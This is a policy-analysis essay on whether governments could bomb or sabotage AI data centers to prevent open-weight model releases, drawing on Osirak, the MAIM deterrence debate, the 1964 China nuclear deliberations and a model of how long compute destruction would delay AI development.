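The process could take less than six months. The Americans spent part of that time checking the photographs, and the two governments disagreed about whether to try diplomacy first. A government that had settled its policy in advance could decide much faster, and one already at war could attack almost at once. Ukraine hit three of Yandex's data centers within four nights. Detection and confirmation would still take time, and they are the harder steps for a training run.

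If a government completed all four steps in 30 days, whether it beat the deadline would depend on how the developer stored its checkpoints. If the developer sent a copy to another site every week, the latest outside copy would be from day 28, so a strike on day 30 would destroy the chips and two days of training progress. If the developer kept everything in one building until training ended, the strike would destroy the entire half-trained model. To know which case it faced, the attacker would need to know the company's backup routine, which satellite images couldn't show.

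A longer training run would give the attacker more time to act. It would also produce more late checkpoints worth copying, so someone might take a usable copy well before the run ended.

An attacker could strike even earlier by bombing a data center under construction. That would give the attacker a year or two to decide, but the strike would not target a particular release, because the data center could be used to train any number of models or to serve customers.

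### A model never goes critical

Israel's deadline for striking Osirak was the reactor's startup, which was a physical change. A training run has no similar physical change. The model improves throughout, sometimes in jumps, while the data center looks the same from outside.

R1-Zero shows how quickly a model can improve during training. DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and science, and periodically tested it on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 198 hours, a little over eight days. One jump came after step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers. An observer measuring the site's power use would have seen the same 512 chips running before and after the change.

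DeepSeek could follow the change because it had the model and could test it. Outsiders usually have to wait until the developer gives them access. Two governments tested K3 quickly. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results from joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a test of 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times.

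The results were preliminary, and the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark. AISI said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public. It also thought its methods probably slightly understated what open models could do. A government that insisted on the best evidence about K3 would have had to wait until after the release.

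If a government had instead bombed K3's training site in the spring because it feared K3 would be the world's best hacking tool, it would have been wrong about K3. But the tests of K3 did not show what could be made from it. By October, more post-training had turned it into K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7% on a test of practical computer tasks, ahead of 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot also said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. So a developer can make a model more dangerous in some respects and less in others after the main training run, and an outsider would learn of this only if the developer announced it or someone tested the result.

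The decision to publish can come just as late. For 11 days K3 was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot could have kept it that way. A developer might also hold back weights it had planned to release because of alarming test results, or give away a model it had planned to sell because a rival had published a better one. Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. Meta chose restricted access for its model in February 2023, but the weights leaked in March. An attacker who had correctly judged that Meta did not intend a public release would still have failed to predict the leak.

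This leaves an attacker with two bad options. If it struck in the first weeks of a training run, it would be bombing a half-trained model of unknown ability that the owner might never publish. If it waited until after the tests and the announcement, it would have proof of what the model can do, but copies would almost certainly exist elsewhere by then. Israel faced a milder version of this problem in Syria, where it had good evidence and six months to act on it.

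### When the developer names a date

One objection is that some developers remove much of the uncertainty themselves by announcing release dates. Moonshot named a date for K3, while Israel had no such date for Osirak's startup. Eleven days is enough time for an air force to strike if it has already prepared.

But the date Moonshot named was for publication, whereas the deadline in the timing condition is when a usable copy leaves the site. For K3, that deadline had very probably passed before the launch. On 16 July the public could already use K3 through Moonshot's website, apps and programming interface. The company was also working with "inference partners", outside firms that would run K3 for their own customers. Moonshot did not say whether these partners already had the weights, but they would have needed them to test their systems on the full model. An attacker who destroyed the training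 site on 17 July would also have had to find and destroy all these copies and any backups.

A developer's past releases give an earlier warning. Given Moonshot's record, a government could reasonably assume that the company will publish K4, and could start preparing before the training run begins. This is the best version of the objection because it doesn't depend on an announcement made after the model is finished. The record is strong evidence that Moonshot will publish, but the government would still have to find the site and guess what K4 could do. To justify an attack at that stage, it would have to argue that any large open model from Moonshot was too dangerous to allow, which is a much broader claim than Israel made about one reactor.

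A government could judge the danger partly from the progress of closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time of its tests, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that saw a frightening ability in a closed model could therefore expect an open one to match it roughly half a year later, about as long as Israel took to act in Syria. This forecast is rough. Two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. The forecast also does not identify the developer or the site. AISI recommends using the gap to strengthen defenses against hacking, which help no matter who releases the model.

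A strike after an announcement could still take the developer's service offline and destroy chips the company needed for its next model. It might delay the upload if staff were in danger or had lost access to their systems. But anyone with a surviving copy of K3 and a fast connection could upload it in less than half an hour. To prevent the release, the attacker would have to destroy every copy or persuade everyone who held one to keep it private.

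A government could try persuasion without finding the copies. It could threaten the company, offer it something in return for withholding the weights, or press the country where it is based. In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House made his accusations about K3 five days before the weights were due, and Moonshot still published the weights on schedule. But he was not threatening force, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a credible threat of attack.

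Blocking the download would be easier than bombing a data center. Hugging Face could remove a page if a court ordered it to, but the K3 page also linked to ModelScope, a Chinese site that offers models for download. Once people were sharing LLaMA by torrent, they didn't need a hosting site. A block imposed before the upload might delay the release by a few hours or days.

A strike might make publication more likely. Scientific American reported that Moonshot ran so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3. A developer whose servers had been bombed would have far less capacity, and so less reason to keep the model to itself. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model for customers the developer could no longer serve. The developer or its government might also publish them in retaliation, which would take almost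 no money or effort.

Developers will announce a release in advance only if they feel safe doing so. Moonshot announced its dates because publicity helped the launch. If governments began to attack models before their release, a developer could post the files first and announce them afterward, as Mistral did in 2023.

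## Proposals to sabotage or bomb AI projects

Several writers have argued that governments should be ready, or probably will be, to attack a rival's AI project to stop it from building superintelligence or something close to it. None of them calls for an attack to keep a developer from publishing its weights, and the most detailed proposal deals with publication in a completely different way.

### Airstrikes to enforce a treaty

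In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME magazine that building superhuman AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone on Earth. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement broke the ban, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*). He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

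Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes to enforce a treaty. The treaty would apply to both open and closed developers, because he expected a superhuman AI to kill people whether or not anyone had published its weights.

In 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips and banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If a country tried to evade the limits, the others could sabotage its work, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

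That limit would already rule out most serious open-weight models. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so its main run took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or three times the limit. The treaty would therefore have prevented the release of DeepSeek-V3 by preventing its training.

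A rule of this kind would make an attacker's job easier, because members could act against any large cluster that its owner had failed to declare, without first finding out which model was training there or whether anyone meant to publish it. But members would have to give up most of today's AI development, and China would have to agree to the limits before it could help enforce them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

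The best-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), doesn't need a treaty. It argues that the great powers are already approaching a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it.

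Hendrycks and colleagues start from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs take over AI research completely. Suppose one AI does research at 100 times human speed and its developer runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the developer would do a decade's work in a year. Other states would then face the danger that the developer loses control of its AI, or that it keeps control and uses the AI to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to disable the project rather than accept either danger, and a government that knows this has little reason to start one.

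They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe. Most of the steps have a rough parallel in past attacks on nuclear programs.

| Step | Examples given by Hendrycks and colleagues | Past parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings | Copying a Syrian official's computer in Vienna |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights; secretly degrading a training run | Stuxnet and fast16 |
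| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupting a data center or its power plant | No close parallel |
| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | Israel's raid on Osirak |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers; threatening targets unrelated to AI | The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 |

The ladder gives the other side a chance to back down at each step. Both sides need to understand the steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks on data centers are probably unnecessary, and they want governments to get better at cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to physical ones.

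Hendrycks and colleagues also want projects to stay vulnerable. Burying a large data center could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also alarm rivals, much as missile defenses did before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them in 1972. They suggest that states agree to leave their data centers unfortified and to build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They hope the standoff would eventually end in a slow, jointly supervised project to build superintelligence.

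In a list of frequently asked questions, they deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But they do recommend making the threat more credible. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds two separate claims in the paper: that states will behave this way, and that they should. A person could accept the first and reject the second, or think mutual sabotage desirable but unlikely.

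### What Hendrycks and colleagues would do about weights

The deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is about states, which rivals can threaten because they have cities and data centers to lose. The paper discusses publishing model weights in its part on nonproliferation, which is mainly about terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think threats will work reliably on terrorists, so they want to keep terrorists from getting dangerous models.

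To limit publication, Hendrycks and colleagues mainly propose an international agreement not to release the weights of models above certain levels of ability, such as the skills of an expert virologist. Governments would test models for such abilities, and developers would guard unreleased weights well enough to prevent theft by terrorist groups and leaks by employees who believe that all models should be public. They do not propose securing weights against the most capable states, because they think this would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They say that publicly releasing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower.

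They accept that releasing model weights has clear benefits, including for safety research, and they don't oppose open-weight models in general. They want developers to weigh the benefits against the risks for each release.

Publishing a model's weights should reassure a frightened rival, by the logic of MAIM. A reader defending the paper, in a comment under an essay by two of its critics, explains that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's. The commenter counts stealing weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows that gap, and publication narrows it too. If an American company planned to publish its best model, China would have less reason to attack the company, since it could download the model. A government that wanted to bomb a developer to prevent a release would therefore need a different argument, based on what terrorists or criminals might do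 with the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say what should happen if a government refuses to restrict releases, even though they dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development partly because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Their precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale after signing it. They could reply that all great powers fear terrorists, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would need less enforcement than a ban on building them. This is plausible for a model that could help cause a pandemic, which might reach every country. It is less convincing for a hacking model, because a government might expect most of the damage to occur in other countries.

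### The CNAS report and its headlines

In late August 2026, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea of bombing data centers into the news. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the report, *Superpowers and AGI*. It examines how competition between the United States and China would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on many kinds of tasks, existed or was imminent.

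The report makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to hold an exercise on how the United States might keep China from building AGI and when it might step in. Others are to set up diplomatic channels with China, find better ways to track progress toward AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The executive summary, which includes the recommendations, does not mention military strikes.

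Stokes discusses strikes in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the observation that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions". The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes a passage in which Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

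Stokes therefore wants the government to prepare for a decision about strikes, but does not recommend carrying them out. Many reports missed this distinction. The Chinese news site Guancha ran a headline saying that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centers. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database, added that critics widely considered the recommendation reckless. The word "reckless" probably came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who had said that bombing data centers because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness".

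Exercises of this kind are fairly ordinary. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, describes a series in which participants respond to an imagined AI crisis with a simulated national security advisor. An exercise can also persuade officials that an option is worse than it looked. But Stokes's critics have a point, because a government that has already chosen its targets and weapons can attack more quickly and may find it easier to do so.

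Stokes's own analysis gives reasons to hesitate. According to CNAS, a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. AGI is also less of a priority for China's AI community than for Silicon Valley. If AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, neither government may know when the other has reached it.

The report focuses on the risk of China getting AGI first, and its recommendations don't include stopping the release of a Chinese model. A CNAS newsletter (2026) that featured the report treated Chinese open-weight models as a matter for US regulation.

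### Vague red lines

MIRI's essay on MAIM lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, which marks what a state must not do. The state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see when it crosses, and both must understand where the line is.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. He expects a recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. The MIRI essay counters that this red line is about the last point at which anyone could react. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and its share can grow a little at a time, so no single step seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because making a model better at ordinary programming usually makes it better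 at AI research too.

Delaney replies that even a vague threat can deter. Russia cannot know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably intrude more often if it knew that NATO would never shoot. Delaney adds that a state can show where its limits are by starting with mild sabotage and seeing whether the other side stops. This works only if the other side notices the sabotage and understands it as a warning, and Stuxnet's victims spent years without realizing that anyone was attacking them.

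Publication would make a much clearer red line than automated research because it happens at a definite moment and anyone can see it. But a strike after publication would be too late to prevent the release. The MIRI essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens consequences that outweigh the action's benefits. Only punishment is possible after a release, and a government would have to convince a developer that it would risk a war over a model that was already public. A threat made before the release could be more persuasive, but the government would again have to guess what the developer planned to do.

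### Mistaking one project for another

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on two kinds of mistake. In a false negative, a state misses a rival's breakthrough and does nothing. In a false positive, it sees a danger that doesn't exist and attacks. For instance, American officials might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

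Before the 2003 invasion, the United States wrongly believed that Iraq had a nuclear program. AI progress would be harder to judge, because a developer can advance through better algorithms, which satellites can't see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though DeepSeek had put a preview online two months earlier. This episode is among the strongest evidence that outsiders can misread AI progress, because it involved a real model and well-funded intelligence agencies.

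Fear of waiting too long may also lead a state to attack too early. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it comes close to superintelligence, and so considers striking first. Each side would also have reason to hide its progress, which would make the other's estimates of that progress less accurate.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that AI systems eventually do some of the inspecting. An AI could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing any secrets. The MIRI essay argues that the first part of this plan is circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat, but would have to make the threat before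 its rival let it see. AI Frontiers objects to the second part because the inspection technology doesn't exist yet and may come too late.

AI Frontiers notes that Chinese developers' habit of publishing their models somewhat helps foreign governments. American and British officials could test Kimi K3 directly, but they would need spies or the developer's permission to learn as much about a secret model. If governments began to attack developers that published their models, more developers might work in secret.

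MAIM also depends on AI companies having fairly weak security. If spies cannot get into a company, its rivals cannot tell whether it is close to superintelligence, and if hackers cannot get in either, rivals would need missiles to stop it. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security. But weak security makes it more likely that somebody will steal or leak the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues aim for a middle level, strong enough to stop terrorists but not a superpower. Companies may have trouble achieving this, because an employee who wants to publish the weights already has access to the building. A state that steals the weights may also fail to keep them secure.

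### Would sabotage stop anything?

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, a government can usually tell who launched it, and submarines and missiles that survive it can destroy the attacker. A cyberattack on a training run might fail, and even after a successful airstrike, the developer could rebuild or move the work elsewhere. A country that doubts its attack will work has less reason to risk a war by attacking.

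The MIRI essay makes the same criticism, based on tabletop exercises in which people play the governments of the United States and China. The players often sabotage each other's AI projects, but in the author's experience this has only slowed both sides. These are only a few games, so the results are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

Defenders of MAIM reply that as long as advanced AI needs huge concentrations of chips, as it does now, a determined state could severely disrupt any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, partly agree. They expect better chips and algorithms eventually to make very large data centers unnecessary, so deterrence could slow AI down only for a time. But they think that time could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

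Delaney tried to put a number on the whole argument. For MAIM to hold back American AI development, China would first have to expect that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (about 70% likely, in Delaney's estimate). It would then have to respond with attacks that delayed American development by at least six months (60%). Finally, the United States would have to back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all three is

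0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's judgments, and small changes in them have a large effect on the result. If each were ten points lower, the result would be 15%. Even so, the calculation shows that a person can find every step more likely than not and still expect the whole argument to fail.

None of these estimates covers an attack on an open-weight developer. Delaney's first step wouldn't apply, because no country has a monopoly on a published model.

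### How a mistaken strike could spread

Many of the critics worry most about escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader planning to sabotage an American training run would have to take that possibility seriously, even if it was remote. A missile strike would be more provocative than a cyberattack.

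Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a war might begin by mistake. One state starts hiding its AI work. Its rival wrongly concludes that a data center is training the world's most advanced AI, and fires missiles at it. Better defenses against hackers would make this more likely, because a state that could no longer sabotage a project quietly could only attack it with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that deterrence fails if one side has not understood the threat, a particular danger with a doctrine as new as MAIM.

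But they don't conclude that states should rule out deterrence. An uncontrolled race to build superintelligence could also lead to nuclear war if the state that was falling behind became desperate, and they say they can't tell which path is riskier. This reply works for superintelligence because the alternative to deterrence is so dangerous. A government thinking of bombing an open-weight developer would need to show that the release was comparably dangerous, and explain why it couldn't reduce the danger in safer ways, such as fixing the software flaws a hacking model might exploit.

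### The American plans to attack China's nuclear program

Most developers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an attack to stop the release of model weights would probably be an attack on a nuclear power. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States and Israel struck them. The nearest precedent is therefore from 1963 and 1964, when American officials studied how to stop China from building its first bomb but the United States did not attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the episode as evidence that frightened leaders consider preventive action, but the reasons the United States held back are at least as relevant.

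Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to Strangle the Baby in the Cradle*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over attacking China's nuclear program. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb and hoped the Soviets would help prevent it. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. That September Kennedy asked a visitor from Taiwan, Chiang Ching-kuo, whether planes could carry 300 to 500 commandos to a nuclear site as remote as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. Officials also studied air raids by American or Taiwanese forces.

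Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the strongest case against an attack. He did not think a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power in Asia enough to justify great risks. The United States had so many more nuclear weapons that China would be very unlikely to use its own first, except perhaps if an invasion threatened the survival of its government. Johnson estimated that a successful attack would disable China's nuclear facilities for perhaps four or five years, and he doubted that the United States had found all of them. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American forces in Asia, and other countries would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack.

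On 15 September 1964, seven weeks before an election, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open bombing the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason. They also agreed to sound out the Soviet Union again. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, treated a Chinese bomb as more or less inevitable.

China tested its bomb on 16 October, and the test showed that Robert Johnson had been right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and suspected that Baotou had a reactor to produce the material. The bomb instead contained enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they had not thought was ready to produce it. If the commandos had destroyed the suspected reactor at Baotou, China would still have had the uranium.

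Johnson's prediction about China's behavior has also held up so far. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has not used one in the six decades since. The United States does now face a much larger Chinese arsenal, which supporters of preventive strikes could cite in their favor. But an attack that delayed the program by four or five years would not obviously have prevented that growth, and might have given China a stronger reason for it.

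Johnson's argument is weaker when applied to a dangerous open-weight model. The United States could deter China because it knew where China was and could retaliate, but it cannot deter everyone who might download a file. Someone who believed that a model would let small groups start pandemics could accept everything he wrote about China and still think the release too dangerous to allow.

### What China's arsenal changes

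In 1964 China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Some of its missiles can reach any part of the continental United States. A raid on the nuclear program in 1964 would at least have destroyed some of what China needed to retaliate later, but a raid on an AI developer today would leave China's nuclear weapons untouched.

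China still seems unlikely to respond to the bombing of a single data center with nuclear weapons, because doing so would break its promise not to use them first and invite the destruction of its own cities. Gradual escalation is the more realistic danger. China could attack American data centers or bases in Asia, and the United States would then have to choose between accepting the damage and hitting back. In the first minutes of a raid, Chinese commanders might also not know that the attackers were aiming only at a data center. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation had not deterred past attackers, but their evidence is mostly about targets that had no nuclear weapons.

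If the United States and China destroyed each other's largest data centers, American companies would lose more, because the United States has most of the world's advanced AI computing. A Chinese open-weight developer can work with a fraction of that.

In 1969 the Soviet Union seemed to consider attacking China's nuclear sites, when China already had a small nuclear arsenal. During border fighting that summer, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Soviet Union never attacked the sites, and the two countries opened talks that autumn. Historians debate whether the Soviet Union meant the threat. The episode suggests that a threat can push even a nuclear-armed rival to negotiate, but the threat came after months of fighting, and China responded to it by preparing for war.

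A government that feared a Chinese release could also ask Beijing to prevent it. In 1963 Kennedy needed China to give up a weapon that its leaders badly wanted. Stopping a release would be a smaller concession, because China could keep the model and withhold only the weights. The Chinese government could order a company not to publish them. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Beijing might refuse, or ask for something valuable in return, such as access to American chips.

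## How much delay destroying compute would buy

Critics of deterrence by sabotage say that attacks would only slow AI down. A 2026 quantitative model of attacks by the United States or China on the other's compute estimates that the largest attacks would delay superintelligence by very roughly one to five years, and that no attack in the last year of development would delay it by more than three years. The model does not cover weight releases. An attack would probably delay a release by much less, because another developer could publish a comparable AI model within months.

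### Effective compute

A chip does more useful work when developers find better ways to train. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the computing, every chip a developer owns is in effect worth two. Effective compute counts both the hardware and the methods:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

A developer that triples its chips and doubles its efficiency in a year ends up with six times the effective compute.

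The delay model sets the amount of effective compute needed for two milestones, superintelligence and an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. It then estimates how long an attack would delay a country in reaching each one. The model takes the growth in the world's chips from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and their distribution among countries and sites from Epoch AI's data on large computing sites. Those data cover China poorly, so China's share comes from a separate estimate of about 14%. The model lowers this to 9% by the time of the attack because it assumes the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote rental.

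The delay estimate uses a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so destroying chips also slows the search for better methods.

These results all depend on forecasts of things that nobody has forecast well before, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of attack than for predicting dates.

### Three sizes of attack

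| Attack | What it destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50–90% of existing compute or the factories that make advanced chips | Very little delay from hitting data centers; far more from hitting factories, if done early |
| Medium | Both at once | A similar maximum delay, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

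A country whose compute is growing quickly could lose 90% of it and hardly fall behind. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and the total doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but new chips keep arriving on schedule.

| Time since the attack | Without an attack | With the attack | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 45% |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 23% |
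| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 11% |

A developer that needed 400 units would get them about three and a half months late. If the attack had destroyed only 50 units, the wait would be two months.

Stopping chip production could cause a delay up to nearly ten times as long as bombing data centers would, because most of the compute a country will use in three years does not exist yet. In the same example, after three years without new chips, the country would still have 100 units instead of 800. Only a handful of factories make and package the most advanced chips, and losing them would probably cut future supply by more than 90% for years.

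But this works only early on. A country that needs 800 units of compute and already has 700 can make up the difference with slightly better software. By the time a government had good evidence that its rival was close to superintelligence, the rival would have installed most of the chips it needed. Attackers of nuclear programs faced the same conflict between acting early and acting on good evidence. China would also hurt itself by attacking chip production, because its own developers depend heavily on imported chips.

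The main benefit of hitting data centers and factories together is that cutting off the chip supply still slows research late in development, because a country that has lost most of its existing chips needs new ones. The maximal attack also keeps destroying new data centers as they open. Research gains more from a country's first chips than from its last, so each further loss does more harm as the total approaches zero. This would require an open-ended air war, which would make a peace agreement much harder to reach.

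Even the smaller attacks would be far larger than Israel's strike on Syria, which destroyed one building in a country with no nuclear weapons. The delay model's conservative estimate is several dozen targets, some with several buildings that an attacker would have to destroy separately.

### Pooling what survives

The country under attack would also adapt. Its government could take 90% of the surviving compute, and of any built later, and give it to the leading developer. That developer would stop serving customers and use all of it for research. In the delay model, this nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack.

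Suppose the leading developer was using 25 of the country's 100 units of compute for research. An attack destroys half of the total, and the government gives the developer 90% of the remaining 50. The developer now has 45 units, almost twice as many as before. The attacker would have to destroy about 72% of the country's compute just to bring the developer back to 25.

An attack on chip supply alone could backfire badly, because it leaves all existing chips in place. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might frighten the US government into giving one company more compute than that company would otherwise have had.

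The delay model is probably too favorable to the defender because it assumes the government takes over the compute in the same month as the attack. In practice, officials would have to break thousands of contracts and get chips of different types in different places to work together. They would also be taking computing away from banks, hospitals and the armed forces during a war.

### What could change the estimates

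The delay model assumes that the defender keeps racing and spends as much on chips as it had planned. Investors and insurers may not want to fund or insure buildings that an enemy has just shown it can bomb, and insurance costs in the Gulf are already rising after Iran's attacks. If they pulled out, the delay would be longer than estimated. But a frightened government might replace the private money, or spend more than companies had intended, which would shorten the delay.

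The three-year limit depends heavily on software progress. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer left with a tenth of its chips and no new ones would regain its old effective compute in just over two years. Having fewer chips for experiments would slow progress, and the delay model includes this effect. But in the model, AI also speeds up AI research dramatically near the end. If that doesn't happen, or if researchers need more hardware than expected, an attack could delay developers by more than three years. But if developers eventually stop needing large data centers, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, attacking those centers would cause very little delay.

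These scenarios cover only attacks on compute. An attacker that also hit power supplies or killed researchers, as Israel killed nuclear scientists in Iran, might cause a longer delay but also a wider war.

The scenarios also assume that the attacker destroys the share of compute it intends to, which makes the estimated delays too long. To destroy 90% of a country's compute, an attacker would need a far more complete list of sites than Epoch AI's public database. The chips might also survive a hit on their data center, as Yandex says its supercomputers did.

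Of these, funding seems the most likely to make the estimates badly wrong. If a government believes it is racing for its survival, it will pay to rebuild, and three years is a reasonable upper limit on the delay from a late attack. The delay could be much longer if the money comes from private investors and they become unwilling to take the risk.

A year of delay gained by bombing could be less useful than a year gained by agreement. Iraq spent the years after the Osirak raid on a larger secret nuclear program. A country whose data centers had been bombed would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military control, and it would have less reason to share safety research or allow foreign inspections.

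### One publisher is enough

To stop a rival from building superintelligence first, an attacker has to slow one country. To keep a capability out of public hands, it has to stop every developer that might publish a model with that capability. If it stops only one, then

delay = date of the next comparable release − date of the release it prevented

Destroying one developer's compute would sometimes delay the public's access to a comparable model by only days. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported on 30 April that the three leading open models had all come out the previous week. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi tied at 54 points on an index of benchmarks, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 52. The best closed model scored 60. If an attack had wiped out any one of the three developers that spring, the public would still have had an almost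 equally good open model within the week.

At other times one developer is clearly ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Without K3.1 Pro, the best open model would have been at most 84 days further behind, and possibly less, because another Chinese model could fall between the two.

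The difference between two lags only roughly indicates how long the world would wait for a replacement. Comparing Kimi K3 with Amazon's Ergo is a more direct check. K3's weights came out on 27 July, with a score that closed models had reached in April. Amazon published Ergo 127 days later, on 1 December, with a higher score on the same index, one that closed models had not reached until June. If an attack had stopped K3, a better open model from another country would have arrived about four months later, assuming that Amazon did not depend on K3 to build Ergo.

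The number of possible publishers matters more than the strength of any one of them. Suppose that each of *n* other developers is equally likely to publish a comparable model at any time in the next six months. The average wait for the first one is then

6 ÷ (n + 1) months

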